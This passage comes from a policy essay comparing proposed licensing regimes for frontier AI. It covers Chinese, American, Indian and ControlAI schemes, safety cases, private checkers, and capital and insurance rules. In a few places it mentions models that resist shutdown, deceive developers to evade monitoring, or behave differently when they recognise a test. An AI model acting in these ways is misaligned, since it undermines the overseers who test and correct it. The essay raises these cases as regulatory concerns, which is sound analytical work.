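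Two years later, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) kept licensing based on a negative list. It introduced a "safe harbor" from liability for generative AI, aimed at cases where the cause of the harm is uncertain. It also has tax incentives for small firms, incentives for open-source development and protection for whistleblowers. Support for small firms could ease one burden of the permit, which is that a startup has to pay for specialists and management systems before it has anything to sell.

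### The filing that China already requires

Under the 2023 draft, a provider of AI outside the Negative List can launch its service before filing. Within 10 working days of offering the service, it files its contact details, a description of the service and a safety self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the authority puts them on file and issues a number within 30 working days.

China's actual rules are stricter than this for public chatbots. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, the filing works much more like product approval than registration, because companies have waited for the authorities to accept it before launching. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie Bot to the general public only at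 the end of August 2023, after clearing the process.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and more than 600 by late 2025, or roughly 300 new services in a year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was a total of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, so the number of frontier models alone is unlikely to overwhelm a well-staffed regulator. But the Chinese assessment deals largely with what a service might output, including political content prohibited by law. Judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes rarer expertise and probably more time per model.

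### A veto and a test without a pass mark

Most American bills have focused on the model instead of the company. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

Under the bill, a developer that wanted to deploy a model above 10^26 operations would first run an evaluation designed by the office. The evaluation would measure how much the model adds to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, compared with what a person could do without it. The developer would submit the results with a written notice. An under secretary could then open a review, finish it within 90 days, and prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough about those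 risks.

The under secretary "may" open a review but doesn't have to. The bill makes it a crime to deploy a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, but it sets no express waiting period for other models. Unless the department added one by regulation, a developer could send its notice and release the model the same day. A prohibition three months later would be of little use if the developer had published the weights. The bill is best understood as a duty to notify combined with a veto. One more sentence in the bill would be enough to make developers wait. Under American merger law, companies already have to report large mergers and then usually wait 30 days before completing them.

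A developer whose model the office prohibited would get an explanation and technical feedback. It could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with a 90-day limit, so a developer that lost at every stage might wait about nine months for a final answer. This process is much more detailed than the Chinese draft's promise of written reasons, but the grounds for refusal are narrower. The office could not require tests for other dangers, such as a model that resists being shut down. The definitions also contain a drafting error. They cover a model only if it "is accessible to users in the United States", which excludes unreleased models. A court would probably disregard this condition, because otherwise the pre-release review would not apply to any model.

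Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing regime in 2023, introduced a milder bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for not filing a disclosure statement.

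The program has no pass mark. The department would test the model for things like deception and loss of control and give the developer a formal report. A developer that cooperated could release its model even if the model did badly on every test. The bill does not make clear whether a developer "participates" by signing up and sending its weights, or must also wait for its report before release. The bill sets no deadline for the report, so a long queue at the department could mean a long delay. Because the minimum fine is $1 million a day, most companies would presumably wait. The program would then work much like licensing, although the department could not refuse a release.

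The program is mainly meant to collect evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements" based on the test results. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended a similar order in 2023, with reliable tests first and licensing only afterwards. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Both bills define deployment as providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, so neither would restrict what a company does with a model internally.

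### The charter in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A third American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, and AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license AI that is not banned.

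*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new department was fully staffed and had made its rules. After that, any company that wanted to build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department. A chartered company would still have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter is a company license, and the final approval is a model approval. The Chinese draft combines both in one permit, while the two Senate bills have no company license.

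Companies would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The secretary could also raise or lower the threshold as the technology advanced, whereas the FRONTIER Act only allows increases. But this would let one official decide how many companies need a charter.

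The pause makes the start of the scheme unusually dependent on the government, because nobody could receive a charter until the department existed. A Congress or president that disliked the law could keep the industry closed by failing to staff the department. Government inaction can also block an individual applicant for an ordinary license, but here it would block every developer above the threshold at once.

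An applicant could also fail before the department had looked at its plans. The bill bans the possession, internal use and release of any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to another, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and quotes the sponsors' claim in a press release that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research.

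If the sponsors are right about current models, the department could not approve most of them, however good the applicant's staff and security were. This might be avoidable, because *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, has the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. But it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to speed up AI research without making the model much worse at programming. A chartered company could also follow an approved plan, finish training and only then discover that its model had a banned characteristic, at which point merely possessing it would be illegal. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a company that had ignored early warning signs could face them.

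Those penalties go up to 20 years in prison. According to the summary, they also include a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company, and individual employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms improved its prospects somewhat, but Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself, and the full bill would have to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

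### ControlAI's three licenses

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three kinds of license. A developer would need a training license for any model above 10^25 operations, and would have to present a plan for managing the model's risks and shutting it down. A cloud provider or data center capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute license, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. A company building an application on a licensed model would need an application license, and would have to declare the application's purpose. An independent bipartisan commission would run the system, and fees from the companies could fund it.

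The compute license would cover fairly small facilities. About 320 of Nvidia's A100 chips would reach the threshold, and a data center of that size would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. A low threshold makes sense if the worry is that a developer will spread one training run over many sites.

The application license would produce far more paperwork than the other two, because a very large number of companies build products on a few models. To limit this, ControlAI proposes automatic approval for products that are substantially similar to ones already licensed and add no significant capabilities. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as similar. Leaving that decision to applicants would reduce the license to registration for most of them, while giving it to officials might mean the commission spends much of its time reviewing products such as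 customer-service chatbots.

| | Chinese model law | Romney bill (S. 5616) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Developers and providers of AI on the Negative List | Anyone deploying a model above 10^26 operations (notice only) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations (participation only) | Companies building or selling AI at or above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^25 operations, larger data centers, application makers |
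| When | Before research or provision | Before release | Before release | Before development and again before release | Before training, operating a data center or building an application |
| What they show | Staff, management systems, funding, safety reports | Results of the office's evaluation | Whatever the department requests, including weights | Development plans and access to infrastructure | Risk plans, customer checks or intended uses |
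| Who decides | National AI office | Under secretary in the Commerce Department, who can veto | Nobody; the Energy Department tests and reports | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Independent commission |
| Time limit | 10 working days, then 45 days, plus 10 if extended | 90 days if there is a review | None | None in the sponsors' summary | None |
| Penalty | Up to 4% of last year's revenue | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | None stated |

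Only the Chinese draft and the Romney bill set a clear deadline for a decision. The deadline matters less in the Romney bill, because the developer can release the model while the office is still reviewing the application. Deadlines matter most where an activity stays illegal until the agency approves it, and both the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and ControlAI's scheme would need them. Without a deadline, an agency could in effect refuse an applicant without giving reasons, by not answering.

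### India's two-week permission rule

On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users in India. The advisory did not explain how to apply, what the ministry would consider or when it would answer. Startup founders and investors protested, and within days the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the requirement was meant for large platforms and did not apply to startups. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and telling companies to label unreliable models instead.

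## Technical standards an applicant must meet and who checks them

Most AI licensing proposals require applicants to submit safety reports or test results, but few specify what these must show. The Chinese draft requires measures that keep AI "safe and controllable", and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no standard for passing. An official deciding whether to grant a license would need a standard to judge the documents against, and either the expertise to apply it or someone else to do the checking.

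### Methods, outcomes and management processes

A standard can prescribe a method, set an outcome or require a management process. The same goal can usually take any of these forms.

| Kind of rule | On the road | For model weights | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Fit winter tires from November to March | Encrypt the weights and store them only on approved machines | Whether the developer did it |
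| Outcome | Stop from a given speed within a set distance | A team of hired intruders must fail to copy the weights | The result of the test |
| Management process | A trucking company must assess its risks and follow a safety plan | The developer must work out who might steal the weights and follow a plan to stop them | Whether the plan makes sense and the staff follow it |

Hadfield and Clark (2026) explain in *Regulatory Markets* that regulators turned to regulating outcomes and management processes to make use of what companies know about their own business. American laws on advanced AI rely mostly on rules for management processes. China has gone further in regulating methods and outcomes. A Chinese technical standard for generative AI requires developers to build banks of test questions, including at least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must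 refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. These refusal rates are easy to check, but they don't measure how much the model could help someone who keeps rephrasing a request.

### What the applicant would have to show

The written risk framework is the most familiar requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, and chooses whether to release a model or use it internally. Each year, an outside auditor would use the framework and the company's records to report on whether the developer had "substantially complied". A company would do badly if it released a model that it should have held back under its own framework. Auditors already know how to do this kind of work. But a company can comply fully with a weak framework, so the bill also directs the Commerce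 Department to set minimum requirements.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are much harder to judge. A developer might submit the model's scores on virology questions, the results of simulated cyberattacks, and reports from red teams, who deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. The model fails if it crosses a danger threshold and the developer's safeguards are too weak for that level of ability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that a regulator could then demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing release.

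These tests are still immature. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *From Principles to Rules* that best practices did not yet exist, and two years later Hadfield and Clark still described the study of how models might help make biological weapons as being in its "very early days". A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because a model that doesn't give working instructions for an attack might do so if the tester asked better. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and an AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, passed emissions tests because engineers had written software to recognize the test.

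Protection of the weights is easier to measure, because companies have been hiring people to break into their computers for decades. An applicant could submit lists of who has access, descriptions of its defenses, and a report from a hired team that tried to steal the weights. It would fail if the team succeeded. RAND has defined five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. At SL3, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company met SL3, so every developer would have failed if a license had required it then. The top levels are meant to stop the most capable states, and a developer would probably need help from its own country's intelligence agencies to reach them. They are also difficult to verify, because a hired team's failure to break in is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail too.

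For incident response, the applicant would submit a plan, the names of those in charge and the results of drills. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. The term covers stolen or altered weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. A company that never notices the theft of its weights doesn't miss any deadline, so an examiner would learn more from staging a fake theft and seeing whether anyone reacts than from checking for missed deadlines.

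### Safety cases

A safety case combines the other evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write safety cases. Belfield proposes that AI developers submit one before a large training run, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its plans for testing. Schuett and colleagues suggest one before deployment, when the developer can test the finished model.

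Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help a non-expert make a biological weapon. It admits that the model has the necessary knowledge, but argues that a filter blocks 99 out of 100 dangerous requests and that a separate monitor catches 99 out of 100 of those that get through. On these invented figures, only one dangerous request in 10,000 would succeed:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches requests that fooled the filter as often as it catches others. If the same trick fools both, the true figure could be close to one in 100. A good reviewer would look for this kind of hidden assumption and ask the developer to test the two safeguards together.

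The developer has to make the safety case, which fails if an essential step lacks good support, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. This approach suits a fast-changing technology because the regulator doesn't have to predict every safeguard a company might use. Schuett and colleagues think it is much easier for officials to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules for them.

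A safety case is no stronger than the tests it cites, and the developer chooses the evidence. A skilled writer can make a weak argument look thorough. A safety case written before training also relies on forecasts of the model's capabilities. It can show that the developer has good security and a plan for testing, but it can't prove that the finished model will be safe.

### Starting with principles

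Schuett and colleagues distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, from principles, such as an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed". Drivers can check their speed against the limit on the speedometer, but they may disagree with the police about what speed is reasonable. Rules are cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and leave companies free to invent better safeguards.

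For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level, and moving toward rules as good practices emerge. Some requirements, such as which facts about a model a developer must report, could be rules from the start. In the meantime, regulators would watch developers closely, perhaps by placing staff in the companies' offices. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules toward principles. But according to the paper, early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did because the US military had developed the technology, whereas most AI experts work for the companies.

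Schuett and colleagues do not say whether governments should enforce the principles through licensing, which would make vague standards a bigger problem for companies. A company already in business can keep working while it discusses with its regulator what "acceptable" means, but a license applicant has to wait. Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty because they are few and rich. That is true of OpenAI and Google, but newcomers would also need a license, and they have to convince investors they will get one. A licensing law would therefore need firm rules on at least what examiners can already measure, mainly security and reporting, and could leave the standard for dangerous capabilities more open.

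### Licensing the checkers

The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage of government expertise by licensing private checkers. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough and whether they followed their own framework.

An organization that wants such a license would submit a plan to the Under Secretary for AI Security describing the tests and methods it intends to use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them. The plan would also list any subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"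 in the models it assesses. Panels of experts could advise on the decision.

The bill defines that phrase as safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is an outcome standard, but it is an odd one to measure because a model that might cure several diseases could pass with a risk that would disqualify a chatbot, and the developer will usually know most about the benefits. The bill sets no benchmarks and asks applicants to propose them, which suggests that its drafters did not think a settled test existed in July 2026.

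The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the organization's plan was materially misleading, if the organization departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. Using outdated methods, breaching its legal duties, and verifying models that turn out not to be acceptably safe are also grounds for revocation. In the last case, the organization can keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the models were not acceptably safe because the developer failed to make that correction.

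The checker would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not hold back an unfavorable report. The developer would have 14 days to say what it intends to do, and the checker would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. An unfavorable opinion would not by itself stop the developer from training or releasing anything, because the verification section sets penalties for withholding access or failing to respond, but not for declining a recommended correction. If there were an imminent catastrophic risk, the checker would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop.

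A licensing law could require a developer to get a favorable opinion from one of the same checkers before it receives a license. The government would then need fewer specialists, although it would still need enough to tell good checkers from bad ones. This requirement would also make the checker's opinion worth billions of dollars to the company that pays for it.

### When the developer chooses its own checker

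A developer that can choose among several licensed checkers has a reason to pick the most lenient, and the checkers know that being strict could lose them a customer. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the yearly compliance audit, and it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verification organizations to the Under Secretary. Neither measure removes a checker's fear of losing next year's contract. Only a handful of developers are above the revenue and spending thresholds, so one contract could be a large part of a checker's income.

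Hadfield and Clark (Jack Clark works at Anthropic) would base AI regulation on licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as high confidence that a model does not help people make biological weapons. The private regulators would develop ways to achieve it, and every AI company would have to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would compete on price and convenience but not on strictness, because any that failed to deliver the required outcome would lose its license. The system is meant to attract talent and investment into regulatory methods that governments are bad at developing.

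The system depends on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator has achieved the outcome. For self-driving cars, it could count accidents. But AI catastrophes should be so rare that a careless regulator and a strict one might both have clean records for ten years. The government would have to repeat some of the tests itself to tell them apart, and the FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to order extra assessments to check earlier findings.

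Hadfield and Clark acknowledge much of this. They warn that two or three AI companies may be too few to support competing regulators, and suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easier. Easier switching keeps prices down, but it also helps companies leave a regulator for being strict. Their main cautionary example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes. The FRONTIER Act provides the oversight but also a broad shield. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed checker only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection nobody might take the job, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small testing firm. But under this shield, a careless checker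 would have little to fear except losing its license.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates how private regulators would respond to different kinds of government payment. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can invest in good tests, which costs 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or save the money and catch none. The companies see what the regulator has chosen before deciding whether to be safe. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers.

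Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch sounds efficient, but it failed in the simulation. Good tests frighten companies into behaving safely, which leaves nobody to catch and no bounty to collect. The regulator has spent 1 unit for nothing, gives up its tests, and the companies go back to cutting corners. What worked better was to pay every regulator and withdraw the payment if it missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this a vigilant incentive. Where companies behave safely only under a good regulator, it makes good tests worthwhile if:

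payment > extra cost of good tests ÷ (1 − p²)

Here p is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. If p is zero and being careful costs an extra 1, any payment above 1 is enough. The simulation used 1.2, so a careful regulator earned 0.2 and a careless one earned nothing. Some regulators still stayed careless, and the scheme slowed companies unnecessarily where the risks were low.

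The FRONTIER Act's rule on revocation works a little like a vigilant incentive, because a checker that misses a danger can lose its license and all its future fees. But both depend on the government discovering the miss, and the simulation assumes that it does. The simulation also matches each company with a regulator, so no company can seek out a lenient one. It is good evidence against bounties but provides very little evidence about the conflict of interest. The obvious remedy for that conflict is for the agency to assign the checkers and pay them from fees it collects from all developers. This would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but the part most worth giving up is checkers' competition for the approval of the companies they check.

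### Approval modeled on aircraft certification

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a government regulator approve models one by one, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need a Training Authorization before training a model above a high compute threshold. To get one, it would have to describe the model, give a timetable, forecast how the model's abilities will grow, and show that agreed safety and security measures are in place.

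While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator and the developer would draw up a Certification Basis, a list of specific release requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a deployment card stating the conditions under which the company could offer it, along with safety duties that continue after release. This order makes more sense than the Chinese draft's because each piece of evidence is due when the developer can produce it. But the developer will already have spent heavily on training when the two sides settle the requirements, so it will push hard for ones its model can meet.

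Salvador lists several obstacles, including secret use of a model inside the company and harm to innovation. The most serious are that the list of requirements has to be complete and that each requirement needs a reliable experiment. Engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI can fail.

The record of aircraft certification is also less reassuring than the report suggests. The report's count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 leaves out the 346 people killed when Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed off Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019. Hadfield and Clark blame badly underfunded oversight and heavy reliance on companies to certify their own complex systems. An AI regulator with few experts would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way.

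### Drug trials as a comparison

Supporters of approval for AI models often point to the history of US drug regulation. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after testing its flavor, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. As Salvador recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it also required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

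Daniel Carpenter, a historian of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell object that drug approval works because a trial tests a defined product for a defined use. Later patients get the same substance at a known dose for the same illness as the trial patients did, so the trial's results apply to them too. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and its developer and customers keep changing it.

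A trial is also too small to rule out rates of harm that matter when a model has millions of users. If 3,000 people try a model and none of them causes serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be acceptable for a drug, because the harm falls mainly on patients, and doctors can watch for it. But if a model has 100 million users, even a rate of one in a million means 100 people causing serious harm, possibly to many others. The testers are also unlikely to include the most determined attackers.

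The objection is weaker when the regulator tests for one specific danger. It could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon. This is close to a drug trial, and the Romney bill's evaluation would have measured much the same thing. A major change to the model would call for another trial. A regulator could approve a model as safe enough in this one respect without claiming to have shown that it is safe in general.

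Licensing a company for its processes mostly avoids the objection for security and incident response, because the examiner no longer has to define the product. The examiner can attack the company's computers or stage an emergency, and the results apply to every model the company keeps there. But a similar objection applies to how a company tests its models and decides to release them. A drug inspector can approve a factory's procedures because trials have already shown that the pill works. Without those trials, a factory could follow its procedures perfectly and still make useless pills. In AI, nobody has yet shown that developers with better procedures reliably produce safer models, and with so few developers and so few disasters, it could take a long time to find out.

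An examiner could at least check whether a company understands its own models by comparing the developer's forecasts, as in Salvador's Training Authorization, with test results at each stage of training. A company whose forecasts were repeatedly wrong would have a weak claim to a license for its next model, even if its paperwork was good.

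## Capital and insurance requirements

A licensing authority might examine an applicant's finances for three reasons, each of which calls for a different test: victims could need compensation, safety work has to continue when investment runs out, and someone has to close a failed developer down safely. A law could combine these into a general requirement for sound finances, as the Chinese draft more or less does by requiring suitable funding.

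The compensation an applicant might owe depends on how much harm it could do, so the examiner would compare that compensation with the applicant's assets and insurance. Safety work also needs funding in a downturn, so the examiner could ask whether the company has enough cash to pay its security and safety staff for, say, 18 months without new investment. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that many AI startups lose money quickly and can lose their investors if they don't grow as promised. A company in that position will be tempted to cut work that doesn't bring in customers, including safety work.

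An orderly shutdown is cheaper but needs money that other creditors can't reach. Somebody has to guard or destroy the weights, and keep monitoring the model for misuse until customers have moved elsewhere. The weights may also be the most valuable thing a bankrupt developer owns, and its creditors will want to sell them to the highest bidder. Capital requirements don't control who buys the weights, so a license would have to restrict that separately.

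A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. One with $10 billion in data centers and no cash could eventually compensate victims, but might not be able to pay its security staff next month. A startup with enough cash to operate for two years could still be unable to cover a tenth of the damages from a major accident.

### The judgment-proof problem

Compensation matters for safety as well as fairness to victims, because a company that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million that is considering a nuclear plant. A serious accident would cause $1 billion of harm, but a court could take only the $200 million. The utility is "judgment-proof", meaning it can't pay the full damages, so it will treat a $1 billion accident like a $200 million one.

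Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and cuts the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. (These figures are invented.) The expected savings are:

for society: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

for the utility: 1% × $200 million = $2 million

The precaution is worth twice its cost to society, but the utility would spend $5 million to save $2 million, so it skips it. With $500 million in assets, it would save $5 million and break even. In general, for a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm, a precaution pays if:

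assets ≥ cost of the precaution ÷ reduction in the probability of an accident

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing even if an accident happens. The precaution would then remove all of the utility's expected liability instead of half, so $250 million in assets would be enough. But this works only if a court can tell what proper care would have been, which is difficult for a technology without settled safety practices.

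Judgment-proof firms are also too willing to start risky projects. Because the utility bears only a fifth of the cost of an accident, it might build the nuclear plant when a coal plant would be better for everyone.

A license could address both problems by requiring minimum assets. Firms would take every worthwhile precaution only if the minimum equaled the full harm. For example, a precaution costing $9 million would still be worth taking for society, but only a utility with at least $900 million would take it. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) proves that the best minimum is nevertheless lower than the harm. Firms with assets just below the harm have almost the right incentives, so admitting them does very little damage, and some of them run valuable projects.

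In a 1986 article, Shavell illustrates his warning about asset minimums with a chemical plant. The plant might cause several million dollars of damage, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected damage is only about $100,000. Anyone who gains more than that from running the plant should be allowed to run it. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude some of these people, including some who would have been reasonably careful.

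In the 2005 model, a minimum capital requirement keeps out the firms with the least reason to be careful, but it doesn't make any firm more careful. Real companies can respond by raising more capital, which strengthens the case for a high minimum, but they can also hide assets. A large technology group could train its models in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A licensing law would need to count only what the license holder itself owns, or make the parent company guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

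Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that precautions reduce the harm an accident causes, rather than its likelihood as Shavell assumes. They reach a harsher conclusion than he does, that the best policy can be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity altogether. AI developers take both kinds of precaution, since protecting model weights makes theft less likely and a good incident plan limits the damage afterwards.

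### When insurance works better than assets

Compulsory insurance lets a firm operate without owning enough assets to cover the harm it could cause. In the utility example, a fair premium for $1 billion of cover is $20 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. If the insurer can see whether the utility has taken the precaution, the utility will spend $5 million on it to save $10 million in premiums. The utility also has to weigh the full expected harm before building the plant. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset minimum whenever insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

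If insurers can't base premiums on a firm's precautions, insurance may be worse than none. The utility pays a $20 million premium whether or not it takes the precaution, and the insurer pays for the accident. Without insurance, the utility would have $200 million of its own at stake. When premiums can't reflect precautions, an asset minimum might therefore be better, because it leaves the firm's own money at risk.

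The case for insuring AI developers depends heavily on whether insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Insurers can test a company's security by hiring people to attack its computers, and could offer a discount for good security. They have much less evidence about whether a model will deceive its developer, because tests for deception are immature. Compulsory insurance might therefore improve security while weakening developers' incentive to prevent harms that insurers can't yet assess.

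Shavell also argues that financial requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are a firm's own customers and understand the risk, because they will pay less for a dangerous product. For AI, this suggests requiring cover mainly for harm to outsiders, such as people infected by an engineered virus or cut off from power by a cyberattack.

### What reactors, banks and rockets have to show

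American nuclear law has separate financial rules for running a plant safely, compensating victims and closing the plant. Bank capital and launch insurance both mainly cover losses, but regulators calculate the required amounts very differently.

| Rule | Amount | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor: money to build and run it | Construction costs, and five years of operating costs unless the owner is a regulated utility | The applicant's own cost estimates |
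| US reactor: liability insurance | $500 million per site, plus up to about $166 million per reactor after an accident anywhere in the country | What private insurers can supply, plus a levy that Congress designed |
| US reactor: decommissioning fund | Usually several hundred million dollars | The reactor's type and size |
| New US bank: capital | Normally at least 8% of assets for the first three years | The bank's planned size |
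| New EU bank: capital | Usually at least €5 million | A fixed sum in the law |
| US rocket launch: insurance for harm to outsiders | The "maximum probable loss", up to $500 million | The government's estimate for that launch |

The law requires large reactors to carry as much insurance as private companies will sell on reasonable terms, so the $500 million figure reflects what insurers will cover, not what a meltdown would cost. In 1957 insurers would cover $60 million, and Congress added a separate government guarantee of $500 million. Today, if damages exceed a site's policy, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme must contribute up to about $25 million per reactor a year. The total available is about $16 billion.

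Bank capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurer have to. A new bank that plans to have $500 million in assets by its third year needs around $40 million in capital, or about 8% of those assets. A percentage works because a bank's losses come mostly from its own loans and investments, so the possible loss grows with the balance sheet. An AI developer's balance sheet is a much weaker guide to the harm it could cause, because a small company with a stolen model could cause as much harm as a large one.

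The Federal Aviation Administration bases the insurance requirement for a launch on the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a one-in-10-million chance of happening. The estimate accounts for the rocket's path, the debris from an explosion, and the people and property below, so a rocket launched over the open ocean needs less insurance than one that flies near a city.

This is the most attractive method in principle, because it matches the requirement to the danger and doesn't penalize small companies for their size. It is also the hardest to copy, because nobody can say confidently which AI accident has a one-in-10-million chance. A regulator could choose a few scenarios, such as the theft of a model's weights, and roughly estimate the cost of each, but the result would depend almost entirely on which ones it chose.

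The decommissioning fund is a better precedent for AI than it may seem. Closing a developer costs far less than dismantling a reactor, and the regulator could estimate the cost from the company's own plan. A bond would serve the same purpose. To get a permit for a surface coal mine in the United States, a company has to post a bond that covers what the government would spend to restore the land if the company abandoned the mine. If a bank or insurer issued the bond, it pays the government and then tries to recover the money from the company. Bonds work well for predictable costs, but few banks or insurers would issue one for an AI catastrophe.

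### Which AI companies could pay

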